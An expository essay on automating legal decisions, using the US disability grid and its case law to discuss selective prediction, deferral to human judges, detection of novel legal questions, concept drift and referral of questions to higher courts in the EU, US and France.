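The regulations do not specify how much a further limitation has to matter before the grid stops deciding the claim, and courts have disagreed about it. In *Bapp v. Bowen* (1986), the Second Circuit held that a judge could still rely on the grid unless the limitation significantly reduced the range of work available, which meant more than negligibly. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and New Jersey, was stricter in *Sykes v. Apfel* (2000). Clifford Sykes was blind in one eye, and a judge had decided without expert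 evidence that this made little difference to the number of light jobs he could do. The appeals court said the agency needed evidence for that. It read *Campbell* narrowly, reasoning that the 1978 rulemaking had counted jobs for people whose only limitation was strength and had settled nothing about people who also had other limitations.

After *Sykes*, the agency told its staff to follow the decision only in the Third Circuit's territory, so a claimant with a minor extra limitation might be entitled to vocational evidence in Philadelphia but not in New York. At other times the agency has refused to apply a court's ruling beyond the individual case, a practice known as non-acquiescence.

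In *Broz v. Schweiker* (1982), the Eleventh Circuit held that the grid's age bands were arbitrary, because people of the same age differ in how well they adapt, but it accepted the rest of the grid. The Eleventh Circuit reconsidered in light of *Campbell*, as the Supreme Court had ordered, and kept its view. It later let claimants offer evidence that they were less adaptable than their age band implied.

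The use of vocational experts raised new questions, including whether they must disclose their data. Michael Biestek, a former construction worker, was denied benefits after an expert testified that he could do 240,000 bench assembler jobs and 120,000 sorter jobs nationwide. The expert would not hand over the private surveys behind these numbers. One appeals court had required experts to produce such data on request, but in *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019) the Supreme Court rejected a blanket requirement by six votes to three. Biestek had already won benefits from the month of his fiftieth birthday, when his age band changed, so the dispute was only about earlier years.

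### How many claims reach a court

Someone who loses a claim can ask the state agency to reconsider, then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, then go to the Appeals Council, and finally sue in federal court. The Social Security Administration's *Limitation on Administrative Expenses*, part of its budget request for 2027, gives these figures for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025:

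| Stage | Received | Completed | Average processing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial claim | 2,105,000 | 2,361,000 | 226 days |
| Reconsideration | 648,000 | 605,000 | 241 days |
| Hearing | 414,000 | 395,000 | 285 days |

The agency expected about 495,000 hearing requests in fiscal 2026. Judges approved 57.6% of the 355,317 claims they decided in the year to July 2026, according to a private tally of the agency's data by Chronicle Legal.

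Far fewer claims reach the courts. Federal courts decided 13,587 disability cases in fiscal 2025, according to the Ortiz Law Firm, or roughly six for every thousand initial claims completed that year. They awarded benefits in 1% of these cases and sent 65%, about 8,800, back to the agency. The volume was already substantial in fiscal 2010, when the Social Security Administration's *Court Remands and New Court Cases Filed* recorded 12,256 new cases and 6,072 remands. The remands did not necessarily come from that year's new cases, since a lawsuit can take years. About one in six of the people who could have gone to court that year did so, according to the Social Security Administration's *Appeals to Court as a Percentage of Appealable AC Dispositions*.

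In most remands, the court tells the agency to redo one case properly, and the claimants who sue are not a random sample, so a high remand rate does not mean that the law is developing at a high rate. Still, six per thousand is high compared with English parking claims, partly because lawyers can take a share of the overdue benefits if their client wins. A poor claimant with a good argument can therefore often find a lawyer.

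### Old age bands and older jobs

The tables hardly changed while the courts were deciding when a case could leave the grid. A 52-year-old in 2026 falls in the same age band as Campbell did in 1979, "closely approaching advanced age", although the full retirement age has been rising from 65 to 67. In 2005 the agency proposed raising the age thresholds by two years but withdrew the proposal in 2009.

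The agency has managed to change other parts of the rules. Campbell's row used to require claimants to be able to communicate in English and now requires only literacy, in any language. In June 2024 the agency also shortened the period of past work that it considers at step 4 from 15 years to five.

The job data are worse. The agency's main source is the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a Labor Department catalogue of more than 12,000 occupations, first published in 1938. The department last updated it in 1991, and most of the entries date from 1977. The grid relies on an even older edition. Using counts published in 1966, its tables assume there are about 200 unskilled sedentary occupations, and about 1,600 unskilled sedentary and light occupations combined. They also assume that about 85% of unskilled sedentary jobs are in machine trades and benchwork.

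Judges noticed the problem when experts began citing occupations that seemed to have disappeared. In response, the agency identified 114 occupations in 2024 that no longer exist in significant numbers, including reptile farmer and embalmer apprentice. It also now requires extra evidence before staff can deny a framework claim using any of 13 other occupations that several courts had questioned, such as nut sorter and addresser. In the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Updates Occupations List Used in Disability Evaluation Process* (2024), then-commissioner Martin O'Malley said that decision-makers would stop citing jobs that exist only in very limited numbers.

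This is roughly how legal change should work, though it was slow, and it depended on the agency having to name a job. *Campbell* removed that requirement for cases in which a row of the grid directs the result. A claimant who fits rule 202.10 therefore has no specific job, such as nut sorter, to object to, only a regulation stating that enough jobs exist. Brennan thought the Second Circuit's demand for specific jobs was a poor way to improve Campbell's hearing, and he may have been right. But that demand would have kept exposing the 1966 job counts to challenge in ordinary cases.

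The agency has been working on a replacement since 2008. It pays the Bureau of Labor Statistics to run the Occupational Requirements Survey, which asks employers about the physical and mental demands of their jobs. The Social Security Administration's *Occupational Information System (OIS) Project* records that the second round, published in February 2024, covered 477 occupations at about 60,000 workplaces. The project has cost more than $300 million. The agency first hoped to start using the new system in fiscal 2016, and in 2018 the SSA Office of the Inspector General reported a target of fiscal 2020. In late 2026 it was still not in full use. The bureau's research suggests updating such data every five to ten years, so the first usable replacement is already ageing. The agency has nevertheless stretched the third round to eight years to save money.

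A ruling that took effect in 2025 invites vocational experts to use the new survey at hearings before the full system is ready, though the old dictionary still counts as reliable, according to *Vocational Testimony in Disability Adjudication*. This change, too, affects cases that the grid's fixed rules don't decide.

Part of the delay is technical, because the survey groups jobs more broadly than the dictionary does and the regulations use the dictionary's concepts. The agency first hoped to make minimal policy changes but concluded that it needed larger ones, which proved politically toxic. In 2025 it was preparing a rule that would have modernised the job list and, according to ProPublica, almost entirely removed age as a criterion. An Urban Institute brief, republished by Portside as *Potential Changes to Social Security Disability Insurance*, estimated that the rule could cut eligibility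 by up to 20% among new applicants and by up to 30% among older workers.

The National Taxpayers Union argued that the rules should be updated because most people now work in services, have more education and can adapt more easily. Justice in Aging, an advocacy group, replied that ignoring age would be devastating for older people in physically demanding jobs. Both arguments have merit, but they mostly concern age. The Congressional Research Service notes that new job data alone could help some claimants and hurt others. Some people are fit only for jobs that have vanished, while others could do modern jobs that the dictionary doesn't list.

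The agency abandoned the overhaul, including both changes, in November 2025, as reported in Nextgov's *SSA abandons planned disability program overhaul expected to cut benefits for thousands* (2025). Its next list of planned rules, published in July 2026, left the overhaul out, according to the Empire Justice Center's *SSA Announces Its 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026). On 28 October 2026, the agency rewrote its staff instructions on people who can do less than the full range of sedentary work, as described in Newsroom America's *Social Security Updates Disability and Appeals Policy Instructions* (2026). The new instructions give guidance on departing from the grid but leave its age bands and job counts unchanged.

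### What carries over to machines

The grid became outdated even though it involved no software. Its tables are a few pages of text, and the agency could have amended them by publishing a new regulation. Crootof worries about lock-in partly because code is costly to change, but here the obstacles were slow data collection, the political difficulty of taking benefits away, and the lack of a deadline like the one a sunset clause would set. A program could load a new job survey in an afternoon, but someone would still have to authorise the change, and the same people would object to it.

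The *Campbell* distinction between individual and general facts will appeal to designers of machine judges, because a program can store general facts most easily. The distinction is sensible when the rules are made, but general facts change too, and a system that stops parties from disputing them in individual cases needs another way to detect those changes.

An advantage of the grid is that anyone can read rule 202.10 and see that a claimant would win by turning 55, or by showing that they can do only sedentary work. Newspapers and members of Congress were able to argue in 2025 about the treatment of older workers because the ages are printed in the regulations. A program that applied published tables would keep this advantage, but a model trained on past awards might treat 54- and 55-year-olds just as differently without anyone being able to identify the cutoff.

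Humans also find the facts that go into the grid, and a claimant can challenge those findings separately from the rule. If one system interviewed the claimant, assessed their strength and applied the table, it would also be deciding whether they fitted the table at all. It might do this better than Campbell's judge did, since a language model could take the time to ask every claimant how much they can lift, in Spanish if necessary. But an error in its assessment could lead it to apply the table to people who don't fit, so somebody outside the system would have to check a sample of the claimants it had placed in a row.

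The grid produced so much case law partly because it left most step-5 claims to individual judgment, with experts to question and reasons to appeal. Individual judgment is expensive, and the usual argument for machine judging is that it saves money. A system that sent only one case in fifty to a human would give the courts far less to work with, even if its rules for referring cases were as generous on paper.

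## Detecting cases unlike the ones a system was built on

The disability grid leaves a claim to individual judgment when no row fits the claimant. A model trained on past decisions has no rows, so the system needs another way to detect cases it wasn't built to handle. It can use the model's confidence in its answer, or measure how closely the case resembles earlier ones. If the confidence or resemblance is too low, the system defers, meaning it hands the case to a human.

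Recent tests show that models can pick out a small share of cases that they decide very reliably, but there is much less evidence that they can pick out the cases in which the law ought to change.

### The price of a human decision

Suppose a model estimates that a claimant has an 85% chance of being in the right. Whether it should decide the case depends on how bad a wrong decision would be and how much a human decision costs. The computer scientist C. K. Chow studied this choice in 1957. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) restates the solution, which is still the usual starting point.

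If a wrong decision counts as a loss of 1 and a human decision as a loss of c, the machine should decide only when the likeliest outcome has a probability of at least 1 − c. Below that, the machine's expected loss, which is the chance that this outcome is wrong, exceeds c. If an error is five times as bad as a human decision, c is 0.2 and the threshold is 80%, so the 85% case stays with the machine. Above the threshold the exact probability doesn't matter, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, because 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

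*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) uses the same calculation to show that the threshold can also differ between outcomes when one mistake is worse than the other. Wrongly refusing a disability benefit, for example, may do more harm than wrongly paying it.

Chow's rule gives the lowest average cost if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers with 85% confidence are right 85% of the time, and if the cost of an error is estimated realistically. Barry Beavis's case raised a question that also arose in tens of thousands of other parking claims. Counting only the loss to the parties, which for Beavis was £85, would leave out the effect of an error on those other claims.

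Researchers judge such systems by their coverage and selective risk, which *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) defines for legal cases. Coverage is the share of cases that the machine decides, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. A system that decides 400 of 1,000 cases and gets 20 wrong has a coverage of 40% and a selective risk of 5%. Raising the threshold usually lowers both, so a low error rate means little unless the vendor also states the coverage.

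Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every case handed to a human. A newer approach, learning to defer, also considers whether the human or the machine is more likely to be right. It trains the model and the handover rule together, using past cases that record both the correct answer and what a human decided. With enough data, good training methods approach the best division of cases between human and machine, as long as future cases and judges resemble the past ones. But the method needs correct answers to learn from, which a new legal question doesn't yet have.

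### Unfamiliar cases and conformal prediction

A model can be unsure because similar past cases went both ways, or because there were no similar past cases. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call it ambiguity rejection when a model hands over a case for the first reason, and novelty rejection when it does so for the second. The difference matters for law, because a dispute over which of two witnesses to believe is ambiguous but raises no new legal question.

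Novelty rejection applies to cases that are "out-of-distribution", or unlike the data on which the model was trained or tested. The simplest detector flags a case when the model's highest predicted probability for any answer is low. It uses only the model's own output, and it can fail badly because a model sometimes assigns a very high probability to an answer even when the input is unlike any it has encountered.

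Distance-based detectors measure how far a new case lies from the most similar past cases. To do this, they turn the text of each case into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, compared US lawsuits this way. Their system represents each document by 384 numbers and finds the 10, 50 and 1,000 most similar cases that courts had already resolved. They used it to forecast outcomes, but a court could use the same distances to flag cases unlike past ones.

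Neither detector is guaranteed to catch new cases. A court can test it on familiar cases and set the threshold so that it wrongly flags only 5% of them, and this rate should hold as long as the mix of familiar cases stays the same. The share of new cases it catches depends on what they look like, which nobody knows in advance. Textual distance is also a crude guide to legal importance. A parking claim about a horsebox, for example, would look unusual but probably raise no question of law.

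Conformal prediction does come with a guarantee. It turns a model's probabilities into a list of outcomes that remain plausible. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applies the common "split" version to language models that grade answers, and the recipe for court cases is much the same:

1. Set aside some decided cases that the model did not train on, say 99.
2. Score each one by how surprising its real outcome was, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that outcome.
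3. Sort the scores and choose a cutoff. For a 90% guarantee with 99 cases, it is the 90th smallest score. In general, with n cases and an allowed error rate of α, it is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new case, keep every outcome whose score would be no higher than the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.6, the system keeps any outcome with a probability of at least 40%. When the two outcomes have probabilities of 75% and 25%, it keeps only the first, and the machine decides the case. When they have probabilities of 55% and 45%, it keeps both, and the case goes to a human.

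The list will contain the real outcome at least 90% of the time on average, however poor the model is. This holds if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that the old cases and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. A change in the law breaks this assumption, because the order then matters.

The guarantee is also weaker for the cases the machine decides. A list with both outcomes on it cannot be wrong, so all the errors fall on cases where the list has only one. If half the cases go to humans, an overall error rate of 10% can mean that the machine gets 20% of its own cases wrong.

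### How many cases a model can safely decide

*Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions* (2019) reports that models that had to answer every case were right about 69% of the time on a realistic set of human rights judgments. Saka tested how much better a system could do if it could choose which cases to answer. The task was to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found at least one violation in each of 1,000 cases, based on the facts.

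Standard conformal prediction with a 95% target decided 29% of the cases and got only 85.9% of those right, which is the weakness just described. Saka then set separate thresholds for the two outcomes and required a statistical upper limit on errors. The tuned system got 96.8% of its decisions right, but it decided only 14% of the cases. It sent the rest to humans, including nearly all those it would have got wrong.

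These figures come from a simple model based on word frequencies, because the study's two language models scored a separate, balanced sample of 200 cases. Even with 1,000 cases, accuracy for the rarer outcome, a finding of no violation, fell below the promised level in 46% of trials. Saka, who works for a legal AI company, split these 1,000 cases at random between setting the thresholds and testing them, so the results do not show how well the thresholds would work as the law changed.

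Calibration was poor for the language models too. On the balanced sample, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 15.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 20.5 for GPT-5.5, both since superseded. Saka also combined the models' scores for individual facts with a formula that assumed the usual rate of violations, nearly 90%. The rate in the sample was 50%, and the gap grew to about 46 points. A court could have the same problem whenever the mix of claims changes, even if the law stays the same. Santosh and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but tended to be overconfident, so using a larger model would not necessarily improve calibration.

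Lera and colleagues trained their system on the earliest 80% of 102,721 civil cases from federal and state courts in 12 US states and tested it only on the later cases. It used the documents filed so far in a case to predict whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. It was right for 61% of documents, compared with 45% for always guessing settlement. When it gave a win or a loss more than 90% probability, it was right 95–97% of the time, but it gave a probability that high for only about one document in twenty.

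Neither study gives a fair estimate of the share of small claims a system could decide, because human rights cases are unusually hard and many of the US outcomes depended on whether the parties chose to settle. A system for parking charges could probably decide a far larger share. Lera and colleagues' finding about the hardest cases matters more for legal development. Extra information about the facts, the judge and the lawyers improved forecasts for clear cases but did almost nothing for the hardest ones. The researchers could not tell whether the law was unsettled in those cases or the parties knew things that were not in the file. A confidence threshold does not separate these two kinds of case either, so a human would receive both mixed together.

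### Three kinds of legal novelty

A case can be new to the law in at least three ways:

- It may have new facts under old law. A delivery robot drives into Hart's park, and someone has to decide whether it is a vehicle.
- It may have familiar facts and a new argument. A motorist overstays like thousands of others but is the first to argue that consumer law forbids the charge.
- It may have familiar facts after statutes or values have changed, as views of the physical-entry rule had by the time of *Katz*.

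A distance-based detector has a fair chance of flagging the robot. It will miss the motorist's argument if it reads only the facts, but a better detector could find that argument in the defence. If the answer to a case has changed, no detector can find that change in the facts.

Under the disability rules, for example, someone who could still do a job they had held eight years earlier lost at step 4 until June 2024. The agency then cut the look-back period to five years, so the same person, in the same circumstances, now gets past step 4 and may win.

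Let x be the facts of a case and y the right answer. The delivery robot changes P(x), the mix of facts that reach the court. The new look-back period changes P(y | x), the right answer for given facts, but leaves P(x) the same. A detector that reads only the facts gives the same result for the same facts before and after the law changes, so if similar claims keep arriving, it will flag the same share of them as before. More training data on the old law or a better model would not help, because the facts of a case contain no information about the change in the law.

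Confidence scores and conformal prediction fail here for the same reason. Suppose a model gives one answer 97% probability in some group of cases, and then the law changes to require a different answer. The model will get all of those cases wrong with the same high confidence, and conformal prediction will still support the old answer because its cutoff was set using outcomes from before the change.

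A legislature's change to a statute is fairly easy to handle because it has a date, and officials can hold back the affected cases until someone has updated the system. But someone has to notice a change in values, because it doesn't happen on a particular date.

*Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Ovcharov, 2026) measured how much worse models can get at predicting court decisions as time passes. The study used 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions, and the models had to predict from the facts whether the court granted, partly granted or dismissed the claim. Ovcharov trained four models on decisions from 2008–2013 and tested them on decisions from 2022–2026, after the full-scale Russian invasion. Their macro-F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and give each outcome equal weight, fell by between 11 and 27 points. The worst affected model fell from 68.2 to 41.0.

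Outdated training data seems to account for about 18 of the 27 points lost, and harder cases for about 9, because a model of the same design trained on the 2022–2026 decisions reached only 59.1 on that period. The war changed the facts of disputes as well as the rules, so this is an extreme test that doesn't separate the effects of the two. The models were small by current standards and read only the opening of each document. An older word-counting method scored higher overall but lost about as much over time. *ECtHR-PCR* (2024) reports that models that search for relevant human rights precedents declined similarly between 2018 and 2022 as new judgments accumulated.

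Ovcharov found that retraining in date order largely works. Two general-purpose models gained 16.5 and 19.0 points on the recent decisions and lost nothing on the old ones. But Ukrainian judges had made those recent decisions. If the 2013 model had been deciding the cases itself, its answers would have been the only new training data, and it would have scored perfectly against them.

### When no existing authority fits

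New facts and arguments often raise questions that no precedent answers. A model should then report that nothing fits instead of applying the nearest rule. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested this with CaseHOLD, a US dataset built from passages in which a court cites an earlier case. The model has to choose which of five holdings the court cited that case for. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. Every item had an extra option for when none of the holdings was right.

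Six language models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of the altered items. Demir also tried four "decision models", a type of system first released in September 2026 that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30% of the altered items. But it also rejected every option in 26% of the items that contained the right one, whereas each language model did so in fewer than 8%.

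When Demir accepted an answer from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash only if a decision model agreed with it, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of items to 9.4%, but needless human review rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Agreement is less useful if both models tend to make the same mistakes.

Demir mostly used cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the best current models may well do better. But more reasoning won't necessarily help. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that training models to reason can make them worse at declining unanswerable questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can register internally that a problem has no solution and still answer it.

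Developers can directly train systems to abstain when they lack the material to answer. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) started with 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each paired with a passage that answers it. For some versions of the questions, they removed that passage and everything else on the same topic. They then trained reward models, which score other models' answers, to rate an admission that the material was insufficient above an unsupported answer. Training improved the reward models' accuracy at picking the better of two answers by up to 25.6 percentage points, and some of the improvement carried over to American legal questions.

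In both experiments, the experimenters hid existing law that gave the right answer, so they knew that "none of these" was correct. Real gaps in the law are seldom this clear, since a lawyer can nearly always find a precedent that arguably applies. The trial court in *Katz* had a close match in *Goldman*, so training a model to abstain when it can't find authority would not have made it abstain there.

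### Reading the parties' arguments

Perhaps the closest test of a novelty flag comes from Switzerland. The Federal Supreme Court publishes a small share of its judgments as "leading decisions" because of their influence on how courts interpret the law. In *From Citations to Criticality* (2024), Stern, Kawamura and colleagues trained models on cases from 2002–2015 to predict which judgments would be leading decisions. Of the 26,239 test cases from 2018–2022, 950 were.

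The best model had a macro-F1 of 58 when given only the facts, a small improvement on the 49 scored by labelling every case as ordinary. When the models could also read the court's legal reasoning, the best score rose to 71. The reasoning evidently contains much of what makes a case important, but a flag that depends on it comes too late, after the court has written its judgment. The parties' written arguments are available earlier and may contain some of the same information. Stern and colleagues used models that are now old, and current ones might do considerably better on either input.

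The facts of a case also don't show which claims the parties made. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel, 2022) used a facts-only model to predict which rights the European Court of Human Rights would find violated. The model had an F1 score of 75 on claims the court upheld, but only 10 on claims it rejected, which is slightly worse than random guessing. When the court did not find a violation of a right, the facts don't show whether it rejected a claim or nobody made one. A model that estimated the claims as a separate step raised the score for rejected claims to 24, which is still poor.

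A detector could instead extract from the documents each legal ground that a party relies on, compare it with the grounds courts have already ruled on, and flag any without a match. *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors* (2024) tested a related step, having language models identify the factors behind decisions in an area of law without an existing list. The paper presents this partly as a way to keep up with courts as they recognise new factors.

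Relying on the parties' arguments to detect new kinds of cases has its own problems. Many people in small claims have no lawyer, and their best argument may never appear in the file. If a flag brings delay, a party who expects to lose has a reason to present an old argument as new. The detector may also give too much weight to good writing. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models act as judges on questions that would divide competent lawyers. Other models supply arguments of varying quality for each side, and the experiment measures how far the answers shift. A detector that shifted easily would favour parties who could afford better advocates.

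The same set-up might make a useful detector, though. If a model's answer depends on which side has the better-written argument, the law probably doesn't settle the question. Because models write the arguments, the check would also work for people who made no arguments themselves.

The parties can also flag a case, as German taxpayers do with the free-text field on their returns. This is the best chance of noticing that the right answer has changed, because it does not depend on how the facts compare with past cases. A single objection is weak evidence, since losing parties object to many things, but a system could count objections by ground. If the share of motorists who call a charge unfair rises from 1% to 10% over a few years, something has changed, though it may only be that a website has started offering a template for the objection.

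### Few flags would be real

Even a good detector is frustrating to use, because new legal questions are rare among routine cases and most of its flags are false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system receives 100,000 cases a year, that 200 of them raise a new question, and that a detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It finds 160 new questions, misses 40, and raises 4,990 false alarms. About 3% of its 5,150 flags are correct.

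| Detector | Found | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 160 | 40 | 4,990 | 3% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 190 | 10 | 4,990 | 4% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 160 | 40 | 998 | 14% |
| 80% and 5%, then a second check just as good | 128 | 72 | about 250 | 34% |

Catching more of the new questions barely changes the last column, but reducing false alarms changes it a lot, because ordinary cases outnumber new questions by 499 to 1. A second check helps most, but the figures in the last row hold only if the two checks make mistakes independently, and two models trained on the same past decisions probably would not.

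Reviewing every flagged file may still be practical, even if only 3% raise a new question. At 20 minutes each, 5,150 files would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person, in a system that has automated nearly everything else. It would be hard to keep that person alert, because there are 31 false alarms for every new question, and a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 97% of the time.

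The invented detector is also better than the ones Stern and colleagues tested. On their Swiss cases, it would have found 760 of the 950 leading decisions and wrongly flagged about 1,260 other cases, for a macro-F1 of about 74. The real models scored 58 when given the facts and 71 when given the court's reasoning. Their task was also easier in one respect, because nearly 4% of the Swiss cases were leading decisions, compared with 0.2% of the cases in the example.

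The 40 misses would probably be repeated when the same questions arose again, because cases that raise the same question tend to look alike. A detector that overlooks the penalty argument in one parking claim will probably overlook it in the next thousand. If each miss were independent, the chance of missing a question in all five cases that raised it would be 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 0.03%, and the 40 misses would matter less.

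### China's "abnormal judgment" warnings

Chinese courts have used comparison with past cases for nearly the opposite purpose. *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?* (Chesterman, Bennett Moses and Pagallo, 2023) describes software that shows judges similar earlier cases before they decide, and issues an "abnormal judgment warning" if the proposed outcome departs significantly from past data. The account relies on a 2019 report, so details may have changed.

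The warnings are part of a campaign for consistent judgments. Courts previously relied on senior judges to review decisions, but this was impractical and undermined the authority of the judge who had heard the case. Consistency is a reasonable aim, since people in similar situations should get similar results and some unusual judgments are mistakes.

A novelty flag sends a case to a human when it differs from past cases, while the Chinese warning prompts a human to reconsider a decision that differs from past decisions. If the trial judge in *Katz* had used a system with such a warning, the warning would have appeared only if the judge tried to depart from the old rule by excluding the recordings.

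Yet the warning responds to a human's view of the right answer, which a facts-only detector cannot do. A run of warnings on similar facts may therefore mean that judges no longer accept the old answer. If the software also sent its warnings to an appeal court, the court could use them as a list of rules to reconsider.

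## Sending a legal question to a higher court

A human can decide a flagged case, but a first-instance judge's decision binds nobody outside it, so a new legal question needs an answer from someone with more authority. A judge can get one through referral, which means pausing the case, sending only the legal question to a higher court, and finishing the case after that court answers. A machine could do much the same, handling the evidence and arithmetic while humans answer the legal question.

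### References to the EU's Court of Justice

National courts hear most disputes about EU law, such as claims over a delayed flight or an unfair term in a mortgage. Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets any of these courts ask the Court of Justice in Luxembourg what EU law means, or whether an EU measure is valid, if it needs the answer to give judgment. A court whose decision nobody can appeal must ask. Lenaerts (2026), the president of the Court of Justice, stresses in *A Constructive Dialogue* that a higher national court cannot stop a lower one from asking.

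The duty to ask has three exceptions, first set out in *CILFIT* (1982). The Court restated them in 2021 in *Consorzio Italian Management*, a dispute over a contract to clean Italian railway stations. As summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court clarifies its case-law in Cilfit* (2021), a court of last instance need not refer a question if:

- the answer is irrelevant to the dispute;
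- the Court of Justice has already interpreted the provision; or
- the correct interpretation is so obvious that it leaves no reasonable doubt.

The exception for obvious answers is the hardest to police, because a judge can be wrong without feeling any doubt. Under the 2021 judgment, national judges must be convinced that the answer would be equally obvious to the other last-instance courts in the EU and to the Court of Justice. A provision can have several possible readings without raising a reasonable doubt, but judges who know of conflicting decisions must be particularly careful. Judges must also say which exception they are using.

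The Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Michal Bobek, had proposed a more objective test, which would have been easier to program. It would have asked whether the provision had more than one reasonable reading and whether existing case law settled the choice. The Court did not adopt his test and relied on the new duty to give reasons, as *The CILFIT Criteria Clarified and Extended for National Courts of Last Resort* recounts.

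The Court of Justice interprets the law but does not decide the dispute. The national court resumes the case, applies that interpretation to the facts and gives judgment. Other national courts facing the same question must follow the interpretation too, so a reference from one local court can change the law in 27 countries.

The Court of Justice registered 580 new references in 2025, and those it closed that year had taken 16.9 months on average, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026). Another 65 went to the General Court, the EU's lower court, which since October 2024 has handled references that fall entirely within six areas: VAT, excise duties, the customs code, tariff classification, emissions trading, and compensation for air and other passengers. The Court of Justice keeps any that also raise an independent question about the treaties,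 general principles or fundamental rights. It kept only nine of the 76 references sorted this way in 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the General Court*.

The General Court closed 16 references that year in an average of 6.2 months, partly because some national courts quickly withdrew their questions. The five that ended in a judgment took an average of 10.9 months. That average will probably rise, because no reference in the new system could have been more than 15 months old by the end of 2025.

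Eighteen of the 65 transferred references concerned passenger compensation. A government might well automate these claims early, since the sums are fixed and the facts can be entered on a form. Yet courts have changed the law considerably in deciding them. The 2004 regulation provided compensation for cancelled flights but not for late ones. In *Sturgeon* (2009), on references from German and Austrian courts, the Court of Justice extended compensation to passengers who arrive at least three hours late. A program that applied the text as written would have kept rejecting those passengers' claims.

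### Certified questions in the United States

US federal courts often decide disputes under state law, for example when the parties come from different states. Since *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), they have had to follow the state's highest court on what that law is. If that court hasn't dealt with the point, they have to predict what it would decide, which lawyers call an "Erie guess". Certification lets them send the question to that court instead. Florida passed the first certification statute in 1945, and 49 states and the District of Columbia now have a procedure, according to *Avoiding Rejection* (Koehn Breland, 2024).

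*Lehman Brothers v. Schein* (1974) shows that a federal court can guess wrong about state law. The president of a Florida company had allegedly leaked bad news about its earnings to investors, who sold their shares before the public found out. Shareholders sued to make those involved pay the company. No Florida court had decided whether state law allowed such a claim. A federal appeals court in New York predicted that Florida would allow it, as New York did. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the judges to consider asking the Florida Supreme Court. They asked, and in 1975 the Florida court rejected the claim.

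A model trained to predict court decisions makes something like an Erie guess in every case. Better models may be more accurate than the New York judges were. But even when a guess is correct, the court with authority over the question never gets to consider it.

In *Mckesson v. Doe* (2020), the US Supreme Court told the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that it should have asked Louisiana's supreme court about state law. DeRay Mckesson had organised a protest in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, in 2016, where an unknown person threw a rock-like object that badly injured a police officer. The officer sued Mckesson for negligence, and the Fifth Circuit allowed the claim.

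The justices gave two reasons for asking Louisiana first. First, if state law allowed no such claim, nobody would need to decide whether the claim violated the right to free speech. Second, Louisiana courts decide whether someone owes a duty of care by weighing moral, social and economic factors, including how society is evolving, and the Supreme Court thought the state's own judges should do this. The second reason would apply at least as strongly to a machine, because it concerns who should make the judgment as well as who would make it well.

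The Louisiana Supreme Court answered that the duty existed (Justice Hughes, *Officer John Doe, Police Officer versus DeRay Mckesson, et al*, 2022). The Fifth Circuit then revived the negligence claim in June 2023 (Justia, *Doe v. Mckesson, et al*, 2023). The case had still not gone to trial, 31 months after the U.S. Supreme Court's order.

Certification is rare. Koehn Breland found that the supreme courts of Ohio, Nevada and Alabama each handled about 80 requests from January 2000 to June 2023, or three to four a year. Those three courts refused most often, turning down 35–38% of requests in whole or in part. By comparison, state courts declined only about 10% of the questions that the federal appeals court for the western states sent them between 2010 and 2018.

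When a higher court refuses to answer a legal question, the result can be worse than if the lower court had never asked. In *Lindenberg*, a Tennessee jury awarded $3 million in punitive damages, but a state statute capped them at $700,000. A federal trial court asked the Tennessee Supreme Court whether the cap was constitutional, and after seven months that court declined to answer. The federal appeals court then guessed that the cap was invalid, and the Tennessee court later indicated that it disagreed. As of Koehn Breland's article, state courts in Tennessee were still applying the cap while federal courts there were not.

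### French, Dutch and Italian versions

In France, a 1991 law lets the ordinary courts ask the Cour de cassation, the highest civil and criminal court, for an opinion. The question must be new, seriously difficult and present in many disputes. Unlike the detectors that compare a case's facts with past ones, this test concerns whether the legal question is new, and common cases are more likely to qualify. Barry Beavis's parking case would have easily met the last two conditions. Its legal question was arguably new too, because it involved applying an old rule on penalties to a consumer in a car park.

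When a lower court asks the Cour de cassation for an opinion, the Cour has three months to reply, and its opinion does not bind the court that asked. In July 2019 it advised two labour tribunals that a new cap on compensation for unfair dismissal was compatible with an international labour convention. Within days, the labour tribunal in Grenoble refused to apply the cap. The Cour confirmed its position on appeal in 2022. A non-binding opinion allows the question to be reconsidered only if someone in a lower court is willing to disagree with it, and a program that had loaded the opinion would have applied the cap.

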